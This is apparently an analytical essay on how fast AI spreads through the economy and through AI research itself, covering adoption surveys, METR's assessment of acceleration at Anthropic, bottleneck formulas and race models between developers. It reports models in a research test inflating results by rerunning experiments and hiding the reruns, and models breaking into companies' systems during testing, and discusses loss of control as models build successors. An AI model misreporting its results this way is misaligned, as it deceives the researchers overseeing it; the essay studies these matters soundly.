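The analogy with electricity is weaker in one respect, because an electric motor could not help anyone redesign a factory. AI might help a firm reorganise, or might adapt itself to the job so that the firm hardly has to. Narayanan answers that factory owners also hoped for a drop-in replacement and didn't get one. The history of electricity shows that a very useful technology can take decades to produce its benefits, but it is a poor guide to whether AI will need ten years or 40.

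### Power instead of intelligence

The classic argument starts from a system's intelligence, but Narayanan and Kapoor think power is what matters, and they define it as the ability to modify one's environment. People today are genetically almost identical to their distant ancestors but have far more control over the world, because they have better tools and knowledge and can organise in larger groups. By the same reasoning, a mediocre model that runs an electricity grid has far more power than a brilliant one with no users and no access to anything.

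Narayanan and Kapoor place both the benefits and the risks of AI at deployment. A model that can diagnose a rare disease helps nobody until a doctor or patient consults it. Before that, a hospital can refuse to buy the model, an insurer can set conditions and a regulator can demand trials. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many such limits lie outside the AI system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Bostrom's growth relation doesn't include such limits.

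The cybersecurity tests of 2026 complicate this view, because Claude models broke into real companies' systems during testing, when no customer had asked them to do anything. If any model with internet access counts as deployed, then deployment can begin while only the developer is able to intervene, and most of the reassuring checks come too late.

Intelligence might also be a way of getting power. The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to help its developers influence officials and cut red tape. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will get much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting events such as elections. They think chance limits how well anyone can do such tasks, and that people are already close to that limit. The AI Futures Project replies that there is no fixed human limit, since the best forecasters of each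 recent generation have outdone those before them. The disagreement about persuasion matters a lot because many of the limits outside the system depend on people being able to refuse.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their economic claim, that better models will not by themselves overcome the barriers to diffusion, from their safety claim, that people can control AI without first solving alignment. The arguments for the two hardly overlap, and they say it is coherent to accept one and reject the other. Someone might expect hospitals to take 30 years to reorganise around AI and still fear a model that attacks computer networks, since an attacker doesn't need hospitals to adopt anything. Slow adoption is therefore weak evidence about catastrophic risk.

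### Bold adopters and key users

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research automates itself within a few years. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published in the summer of 2025, the group argues that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, while the most aggressive adopters set the pace. Two days before the group's members began writing the piece, the company behind the chatbot Grok had released an untested update, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. The company briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people continued to ask it factual questions.

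The group also thinks that individuals bypass institutions when they adopt AI. A hospital that wanted a sepsis tool in the 2010s had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor can now type a treatment plan into a chatbot and ask what is missing. In its reply, the group cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another from 2024 in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey by the programming website Stack Overflow, 62% of programmers already used AI to help them code. The group attributes this adoption to AI being general and somewhat like a person, so people can consult it as they would a junior colleague.

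Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but this doesn't show how much they use it or for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on a given day. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

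The gap between 12% and 76% is too large to come from a year's growth. The surveys asked about different things, and "clinical decisions" can cover anything from checking a dose to choosing a treatment, so both figures could be accurate. Neither measures how often doctors changed a decision because of what the chatbot wrote, which matters more for patients.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that AI reaches people differently than the internet did. In the 1990s people heard about the internet years before they could afford a computer, and many practised at work or at a friend's house in the meantime. New AI abilities reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think this has made diffusion only slightly faster, though it feels much faster.

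*Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that competition will speed adoption, as start-ups, or companies that ignore the rules as Uber ignored taxi laws, outcompete careful firms and force them to follow. This is plausible where errors do little harm or mainly harm someone else, but bold adopters can lose out when they bear the harm themselves. A hospital that bought the sepsis tool early, for example, gained no lead over one that waited.

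The AI Futures Project's last argument doesn't depend on broad adoption, because in its scenario the only users who matter much are AI companies, governments and the military. In a 2025 survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. That summer the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. These figures are evidence of interest at the top of government, but not of what the contracts achieved or which decisions the employees left to AI.

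### What the surveys of 2026 measured

Some broader measures of AI adoption fell soon after the AI Futures Project wrote in 2025 that its own adoption figures were the lowest they would ever be. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* cites a survey in which the share of Americans using generative AI at work fell from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September. In another survey, the share of working-age adults using it daily at work rose only slightly, from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025.

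Business use then grew in 2026. The US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of businesses every two weeks, and 25% were using AI in the latest results, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). Older Census figures are much lower, partly because the question has changed. The Bureau used to ask whether a firm used AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about "any of its business functions" (Federal Reserve, 2026). An accountant who drafts emails with a chatbot might have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

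Under the new wording, the share was 18% around the turn of the year, so it rose by about seven percentage points in 11 months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American businesses would use AI by early 2030. That would be slow compared with the improvement of the models, whose time horizons double in months, but much faster than the electrification of factories.

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper based on the same survey, found that the 18% of firms that used AI accounted for 32% of employment, because large firms adopt more often. For example, in a group of 90 firms with 10 workers each and 10 firms with 100 each, if 13 of the small firms and 5 of the large ones use AI, they make up 18% of the firms but employ 33% of the workers. The paper also found that 57% of the firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions, so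 many of their workers may never use it themselves.

Measured adoption also depends on who is surveyed. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the Census figure with a survey of individuals from late 2025, in which about 41% used generative AI for work. Employees may use a chatbot that their managers don't know about, as the AI Futures Project would expect. In an October 2026 report by the bank Goldman Sachs, as many as 86% of small businesses used AI, but Goldman had surveyed only graduates of its own business programme, who are probably more ambitious than most owners. Even among them, only 15% had fully integrated AI into their core operations, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

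AI use looks more modest when measured by the share of their work people do with it. Google's analysis of its own AI services, quoted in Richter's *AI May Not Cause Total Jobs Armageddon Afterall* (2026), found use in 68% of occupations, including farming and forestry. But in the median occupation with any use, people used AI for only 21% of tasks. They used it for more than three quarters of tasks in only 3% of occupations.

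A simple product connects these measures to the economy:

gain in productivity = share of work hours spent using AI × gain per hour

Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study that found 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of work hours. The study put the resulting gain in labour productivity between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points, which implies that AI made each hour of use about 25% more productive. At that rate, people would have to use AI for a fifth of all work hours to raise productivity by 5%. The calculation depends on hours of use, not on the widely reported 40% figure, so doubling the number of occasional users would change the result little.

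Profits are an even less direct measure of whether AI is useful. Some firms may gain nothing from AI, while others may gain and then lose the benefit to competition, because if every firm can write reports more cheaply, customers will soon pay less for them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe an even less useful outcome in legal services, where both sides use AI to produce more work for each other. Flat profits therefore wouldn't show whether AI was failing to help or was helping someone other than the firms using it.

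The effect on jobs is also uneven. American employers blamed AI for 208,000 announced job cuts between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month, according to Goldman. That count leaves out people whom employers never hired. Stanford researchers found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 19% lower in the occupations most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones, mostly because firms hired fewer of them, as Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports. They found no general displacement of workers across the economy, and Yale's Budget Lab found no link between exposure to AI and changes in employment. AI may well have reduced entry-level hiring in some occupations before it had much effect on the people already working in them.

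### Eight times the code, 30% more software

Software engineering is a harder test of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because programmers adopted AI early, the models are very good at coding, and few regulations limit its use. If weak models or slow officials were the only obstacles to AI's spread, they should hold it back least here. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. They think AI has greatly shortened the writing and left the rest largely unchanged.

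Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to about eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. Suppose writing code used to take a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes that part eight times faster while the rest stays the same. The time per release falls to

(1 − s) + s/8

of what it was. For releases to rise by 30%, this has to equal 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which makes *s* about 26%. Earlier studies found that developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, so the estimate is believable. If AI wrote the code instantly, releases would rise by only 36% instead of 30%. The calculation is rough, since lines of code are a poor measure of work and AI may have made each release bigger, but it shows how quickly a slow remainder cancels out a large gain.

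A 30% increase is small compared with the eightfold increase in code, but people in many industries would be delighted with it. It is a lot for a technology that programmers have used seriously for only a few years.

Narayanan and Kapoor also examined layoffs that companies had blamed on AI. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026 and credited new ways of working with AI, but it had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under financial pressure. New York State asks companies to declare whether automation contributed to a mass layoff. By late May, only the coffee company Nespresso had said yes, accounting for 46 of about 25,000 laid-off workers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies may under-report. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large cuts because of what they expected AI to do, and 2% because of AI they had already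 put to use.

Federal Reserve economists estimate that the number of coders in the United States is still growing, but by about 3 percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. If that continued for a decade, there would be roughly a quarter fewer coders than otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper software to increase demand for engineers, as it has since the 1950s, which may offset some of the loss.

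Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction depends on people continuing to do the deciding and delivering. They argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every firm can have it made cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a firm an advantage. This assumes that people will remain better at the harder ones. A model that can handle a 12-hour task rather than a 40-minute one already makes many small decisions about design and testing along the way. They also say that society can choose to keep people accountable even if AI becomes reliable enough to work alone. That is possible, but it is a recommendation, and evidence about what engineers do today can't show that firms will follow it.

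The companies that build AI are the hardest case for the theory. They know the tools better than anyone, face little regulation of how they use them, and can start using them before a product exists. National surveys are almost useless for studying these companies. If all the leading developers handed most of their research to their own models, the Census Bureau's 25% would not visibly change. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement was achieved. In his July 2026 keynote, Narayanan defended their framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as his example.

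## AI put to work first inside the companies that build it

The strongest reply to Narayanan and Kapoor starts from that exception. An AI company can be the first to use its own model, starting as soon as the model is useful, and its most valuable use may be helping to build the next one. The company could then build and replace several generations of models while most firms were still deciding how to use the first.

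*AI 2027* relies on AI being used first inside the companies that build it. It predicts that progress will speed up sharply once AI automates AI research, and the stages of diffusion that slow adoption in other industries would hardly delay this speedup.

Some risks could grow over the same period, because a model that only its developer uses is not subject to most of the outside checks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) adds that the rare misalignment in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of the models.

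Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the limits on this loop come from outside it. Better software doesn't produce more chips or electricity. However quickly someone devises a new training method, testing it in a large model may take a long and expensive run. They also expect a shortage of real-world data to hold AI back, since a company can't learn in its own offices how well a model works in a hospital ward. This last limit seems weaker for AI research itself, because a company's engineers create realistic software problems all day.

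### The bottleneck formula

The simple formula for faster research, 1 ÷ (1 − f), assumes that AI does its share of the work in almost no time. Engineers use a fuller version, called Amdahl's law, in which that share still takes a while. If a share *p* of the work runs *k* times faster and the rest continues at its old speed, then

speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/k)

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 spent writing code and analysing results and 10 spent waiting for experiments. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, that part takes 0.9 days and the whole project takes 10.9, making it about 9 times faster. If AI could speed up 99 of the 100 days by the same factor, the project would take 1.99 days, making it about 50 times faster.

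| Share of the work AI speeds up | AI 10 times faster | AI 100 times faster | AI 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 |

In the top row, making the AI another hundred times faster achieves almost nothing, while extending it to more of the work achieves a great deal. The dispute is therefore mostly about the work that AI can't yet do.

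The formula leaves out the time people spend checking the AI's work. Suppose checking it takes a tenth of the time people once needed to do the work themselves. With AI 100 times faster, the speed-up falls from 9 to 5 when AI does 90% of the work, and from 50 to about 8 when it does 99%. At Anthropic, human review became a new bottleneck as staff produced more code.

The formula also treats the mix of work as fixed, so it may underestimate the gain. A researcher who can produce code with almost no effort will use more of it, perhaps to build a small simulation that replaces a large experiment. In one common economic model, output grows with the amount of code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, eight times the code doubles output, because 8^(1/3) = 2. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied standard economic models to an eightfold increase in code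 at Anthropic and concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. He assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. In the GitHub study, eight times the code produced only 30% more releases.

Finally, *p* and *k* change over time. If each model takes over more of the work, the next one arrives sooner and takes over even more. The discoveries may also get harder, which would raise what Bostrom calls recalcitrance. The formula describes a single moment, so it doesn't predict whether progress will accelerate or stall.

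### What the companies say about themselves

According to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. A typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI.

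Anthropic thought the true productivity multiplier was somewhat lower than four, and others doubt that it was anywhere near that. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, the claim means Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours' work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. People also tend to confuse speed with value. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents said AI made them three times as fast but made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

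With each release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns that these speedups depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so they don't translate into faster training of real models.

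In a second test, closer to research, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to work out how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed all the experiments, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

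Claude's ability to choose the next step in research is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone off course and asked Claude models to suggest a better next step. A second Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude may be useful when a researcher has gone off course, but that is some way from being able to direct a laboratory's research.

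OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months, as quoted in thezvi's *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*. The company added that such figures don't measure research progress on their own. The 100-fold figure also doesn't show how large the share was to begin with, and it could describe a rise from 0.1% to 10%.

Some internal data count against a rapid takeoff. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared benchmark forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on real work inside the companies. AI could complete only much shorter tasks there than the forecasts implied. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate also grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because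 Anthropic had not released equally detailed figures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The report also did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the research itself.

METR based its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled on its own investigation inside the company from August to October 2026. It examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR accepts no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

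METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied heavily on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. It found that Anthropic's score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This means the company made progress in one year that would have taken about two at the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

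However, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR itself warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary progress afterwards look like acceleration. The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

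METR tentatively estimates, as Lorica reports, that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On a simple reading, if the pace of research doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without the extra AI assistance, so AI made research about 1.7 times as fast. That may explain an apparent contradiction with Anthropic's August risk report, summarised by Benzinga (2026), in which the company said that its research was not yet moving twice as fast as it would without AI. METR was instead comparing Anthropic's pace with the company's own past pace.

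The Indian Express also reports that staff using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as without AI. This figure came from informal polls and may well be exaggerated. Even if it is right, progress might not be 12 times as fast. In the bottleneck formula, a *k* of 12 gives an overall speed-up of 2 if *p* is about 55%, with the other 45% of the process, such as waiting for training runs, taking as long as before.

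There is some sign of the outside limits that critics describe, but METR did not find them tightening. It saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or new methods that would stop progress over the next 12 months. This finding is the best available evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor on this point, though METR was not confident in it and had changed its mind several times as it received more detailed information.

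Outsiders can't check the finding properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that removing them made METR's work harder to verify.

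METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

### Two tests of research without human help

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was mainly speeding up research by assisting people. Two other experiments tested whether AI could do research alone.

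Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their gains with those of a method humans had recently invented, in which an AI teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had never seen the paper that introduced the human method. Each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time and no internet access.

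Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's figure rises to 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much slower its method made training. Sol also seems to have got its improvement by copying older methods.

Both models made their results look better than they were by rerunning nearly identical experiments and keeping the lucky ones. If somebody repeats a useless method ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. The models' transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol didn't mention them, so a human researcher would have had to check everything.

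Newer models did better, but their results don't prove much about their ability to invent. GPT-6 Astra, which had probably seen the human paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments, so carrying out a known idea was evidently still difficult.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a broader task, which was to research the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data is given unfamiliar data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for running the model and additional money for experiments. The original researchers graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

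The human experts rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed sensible ideas, quite similar to the researchers' own early ones, but abandoned them after small, unconvincing experiments. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

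However, the agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction about this had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew AI had written the submissions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, are prominent sceptics of rapid takeoff. But a repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, and Epoch's independent test found similar weaknesses. A better objection is that the companies have since built stronger models, some of which outsiders cannot test.

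### Faster progress with poor independent researchers

METR's doubling is compatible with these failures, because a twofold speed-up requires AI to help with only about half the work. People can decide which question to ask and when to abandon an approach, while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. The two studies had AI work without people, so they tested the part of the job where AI is weakest.

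Benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, and an agent can improve its score by trial and error. Researchers have no such score for judging whether a question is interesting. METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks and was less sure how far the acceleration extended to broader and vaguer ones.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much AI progress depends on open-ended research. Anthropic argues that it depends on very little, because major ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and in between, developers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it. If only 1% of the work needs human judgment, the formula allows a speed-up of nearly 100 times before AI learns to choose good questions. If the share is 30%, the limit is about 3.3 times. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which share is closer to the truth.

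Anthropic's argument is plausible for the next year or two, since METR measured an acceleration that happened without any obvious improvement in AI's ability to do research on its own. It is less convincing as an argument for a full intelligence explosion, because work that takes people 1% of their time today could take almost all of it once everything else is fast, and the agents in both studies did that kind of work badly.

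### What the rival forecasters agreed

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the two camps. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of strong AGI (artificial general intelligence), which they defined as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. Until then, they expected that automating one part of AI research would leave another part as the bottleneck, so research would accelerate, but not dramatically.

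They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived and people deployed it within the next decade, the result would not be normal at all. This is partly a matter of definition, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move to new tasks as machines take over the old ones, and strong AGI could take over the new tasks as well.

The main disagreement is about whether a company could build such a system internally. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would need a long period of feedback from the real world, which would limit how fast it could be developed. The *AI 2027* group expects automated research to produce it much faster. Even so, both sides thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. The median forecasts of the three *AI 2027* representatives were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

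Some of their shared forecasts already look cautious. They expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, yet in September 2026 Claude agents found an unfamiliar enzyme system after biologists gave them little more than a broad request. The doubling of the pace at Anthropic is also hard to reconcile with an acceleration that is "not dramatic". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Zvi quotes, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set in its own safety policy. But people still direct the research, as the statement predicted.

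### Models that stay inside

The two groups also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic. They wanted the public to learn quickly about capabilities, safety incidents and test results. METR's investigation shows how hard this is even when a company cooperates. Publishing the details that would let outsiders judge the acceleration might also help rivals accelerate, which could increase the risk.

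The Indian Express attributes the acceleration at Anthropic, and the productivity gains its employees report, to unreleased models. The commentator Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, says AI companies run their models with far more computing power than the public can, perhaps 10,000 times as much, so they could do more than the public even with the same models.

An internal model can also work on its successor, with access to code and computers that no customer would have. Keeping the model internal protects the public from misuse, but it also means that independent researchers can't test it and only the company sees most of its failures.

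## Competition between AI developers

When a company finds a fault in one of its internal models, every week it spends fixing it gives its rivals a week to catch up. Competition can therefore put careful developers at a disadvantage, but it also limits what careless ones can do. While several companies are within months of one another, none can easily dominate the rest, and a company whose product deletes customers' files will lose customers to its competitors.

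### Trading safety for speed

The simple race model in Bostrom's book comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first, so a weaker team can beat a stronger one by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. This probability depends only on the winner's own precautions.

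Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the teams mind one another winning. A team doesn't care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can finish first only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth at most *s* − Δ to it. If it lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. The follower will therefore overtake if

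s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without provoking the follower, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

With a lead of 0.3, the results are as follows.

| Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

The follower never wins in this version, but the threat of losing to it makes the leader careless, whereas a leader with no rival would choose complete safety.

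Hanson's argument about spillover implies that the lead, Δ, will stay small, which makes a singleton less likely. But in this model a smaller lead also means less safety. If Δ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 while enmity stays at 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 80%.

However, Hanson's view also gives a reason to expect low enmity. If rivals can copy the winner and trade with it, they lose little by coming second. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.1, the leader again chooses complete safety. Close competition is most dangerous when developers believe the classic argument that the first to finish will take everything, and this belief could increase the danger even if it is false.

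### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams and when they know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is large, differences in ability matter more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
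|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In every row, a disaster is more likely when there are more teams. In the top row, a team that cuts its safety slightly gains a slightly better chance of winning, but its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway. One of two evenly matched teams has more to lose from this than one of five, because it would have won half the time rather than a fifth.

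Adding teams can reduce the danger, however, when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win against many competitors.

The paper's most surprising result is that teams are safest when they know no one's capability, including their own. A team that learns a rival is close behind gains a reason to cut corners. Whether it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability or only their own depends on the model's parameters. Knowing everyone's can be safer when enmity between teams is low and capability matters little.

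Armstrong and colleagues deliberately kept their model simple, and they mention possible additions such as uncertain knowledge, unequal enmities or a race that unfolds over time. The model also has no customers, courts or second chances, and in it safety only lowers a team's score. Garfinkel's cleaning robot shows how that last assumption can fail. A robot that throws away valuables is both less safe and harder to sell, so some alignment work would raise a team's score. The model fits best when buyers would not notice a precaution, such as better protection against theft of the AI system or tests for rare forms of deception.

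### When caution pays

Companies in most industries compete fiercely without seriously harming their customers, because buyers avoid products they think are dangerous, people who are harmed can sue, and a company with a bad reputation struggles to attract customers and staff. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) considers when these incentives would also work for AI.

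These incentives work well for faults that buyers can see and that harm the buyers themselves. They are weaker when the harm falls on other people, and weaker still when it is enormous. A company worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for at most a tenth of it, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company only a tenth of the incentive it should have to prevent the damage. No lawsuit could follow a disaster that ended human control.

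Where the ordinary incentives are too weak, developers may still be able to cooperate. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help: trust that others will be careful too, a large shared gain if everyone is careful, a large shared loss if nobody is, little harm to a company that is careful when others aren't, and little advantage to one that rushes when others don't. An invented example shows how these conditions work together, using numbers for what one company gets from each combination of choices.

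| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 10 | 1 |
| Company rushes | 8 | 4 |

If the company thinks there is a probability *p* that its rival will be careful, the expected value of care is 1 + 9*p* and that of rushing is 4 + 4*p*. Care is the better choice only if *p* is above 60%. If being careful alone were worth 3 instead of 1, perhaps because customers stayed loyal, that threshold would fall to about 33%. But if rushing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, the company would rush even if it were certain that its rival would be careful.

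That last case is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view to people who want their own side to race, and disputes it. It argues that racing raises the risk of catastrophe for the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that one side's decision to race makes the other more likely to follow. If this is correct, advocates of racing have misjudged the payoffs.

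In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, claims that a company can also change its rivals' incentives. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and gives recruitment as an example. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media have sometimes had a similar effect.

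This mechanism is plausible because a small number of researchers can choose among many employers. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story. Thezvi suspects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates mention the practice because they think it will help them get hired. He also objects that Anthropic has to build powerful AI quickly to exert this influence, which encourages others to do the same. Amodei concedes much of this, writing that the commercial race to the bottom is "very real", that a leading company has more influence over the others, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

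### Stopping together

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange and builds a model to explain the difficulty.

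Two companies keep improving their technology. Either can stop for good at any time and keep earning money from what it has already built. Further development by whichever company is ahead risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. A company deciding whether to continue compares how fast further development raises its profits with how likely it is to cause a disaster. If another month of work would permanently raise profits by 5%, continuing is worthwhile if the risk of disaster that month is below 5%.

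A risk limit of 5% a month is generous, because it compounds to 46% over a year. The companies in the model accept such a risk because they consider only their own lost profits, not the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Even a monopolist would take some risk for the same reason, but competition can push the technology further than a monopolist would.

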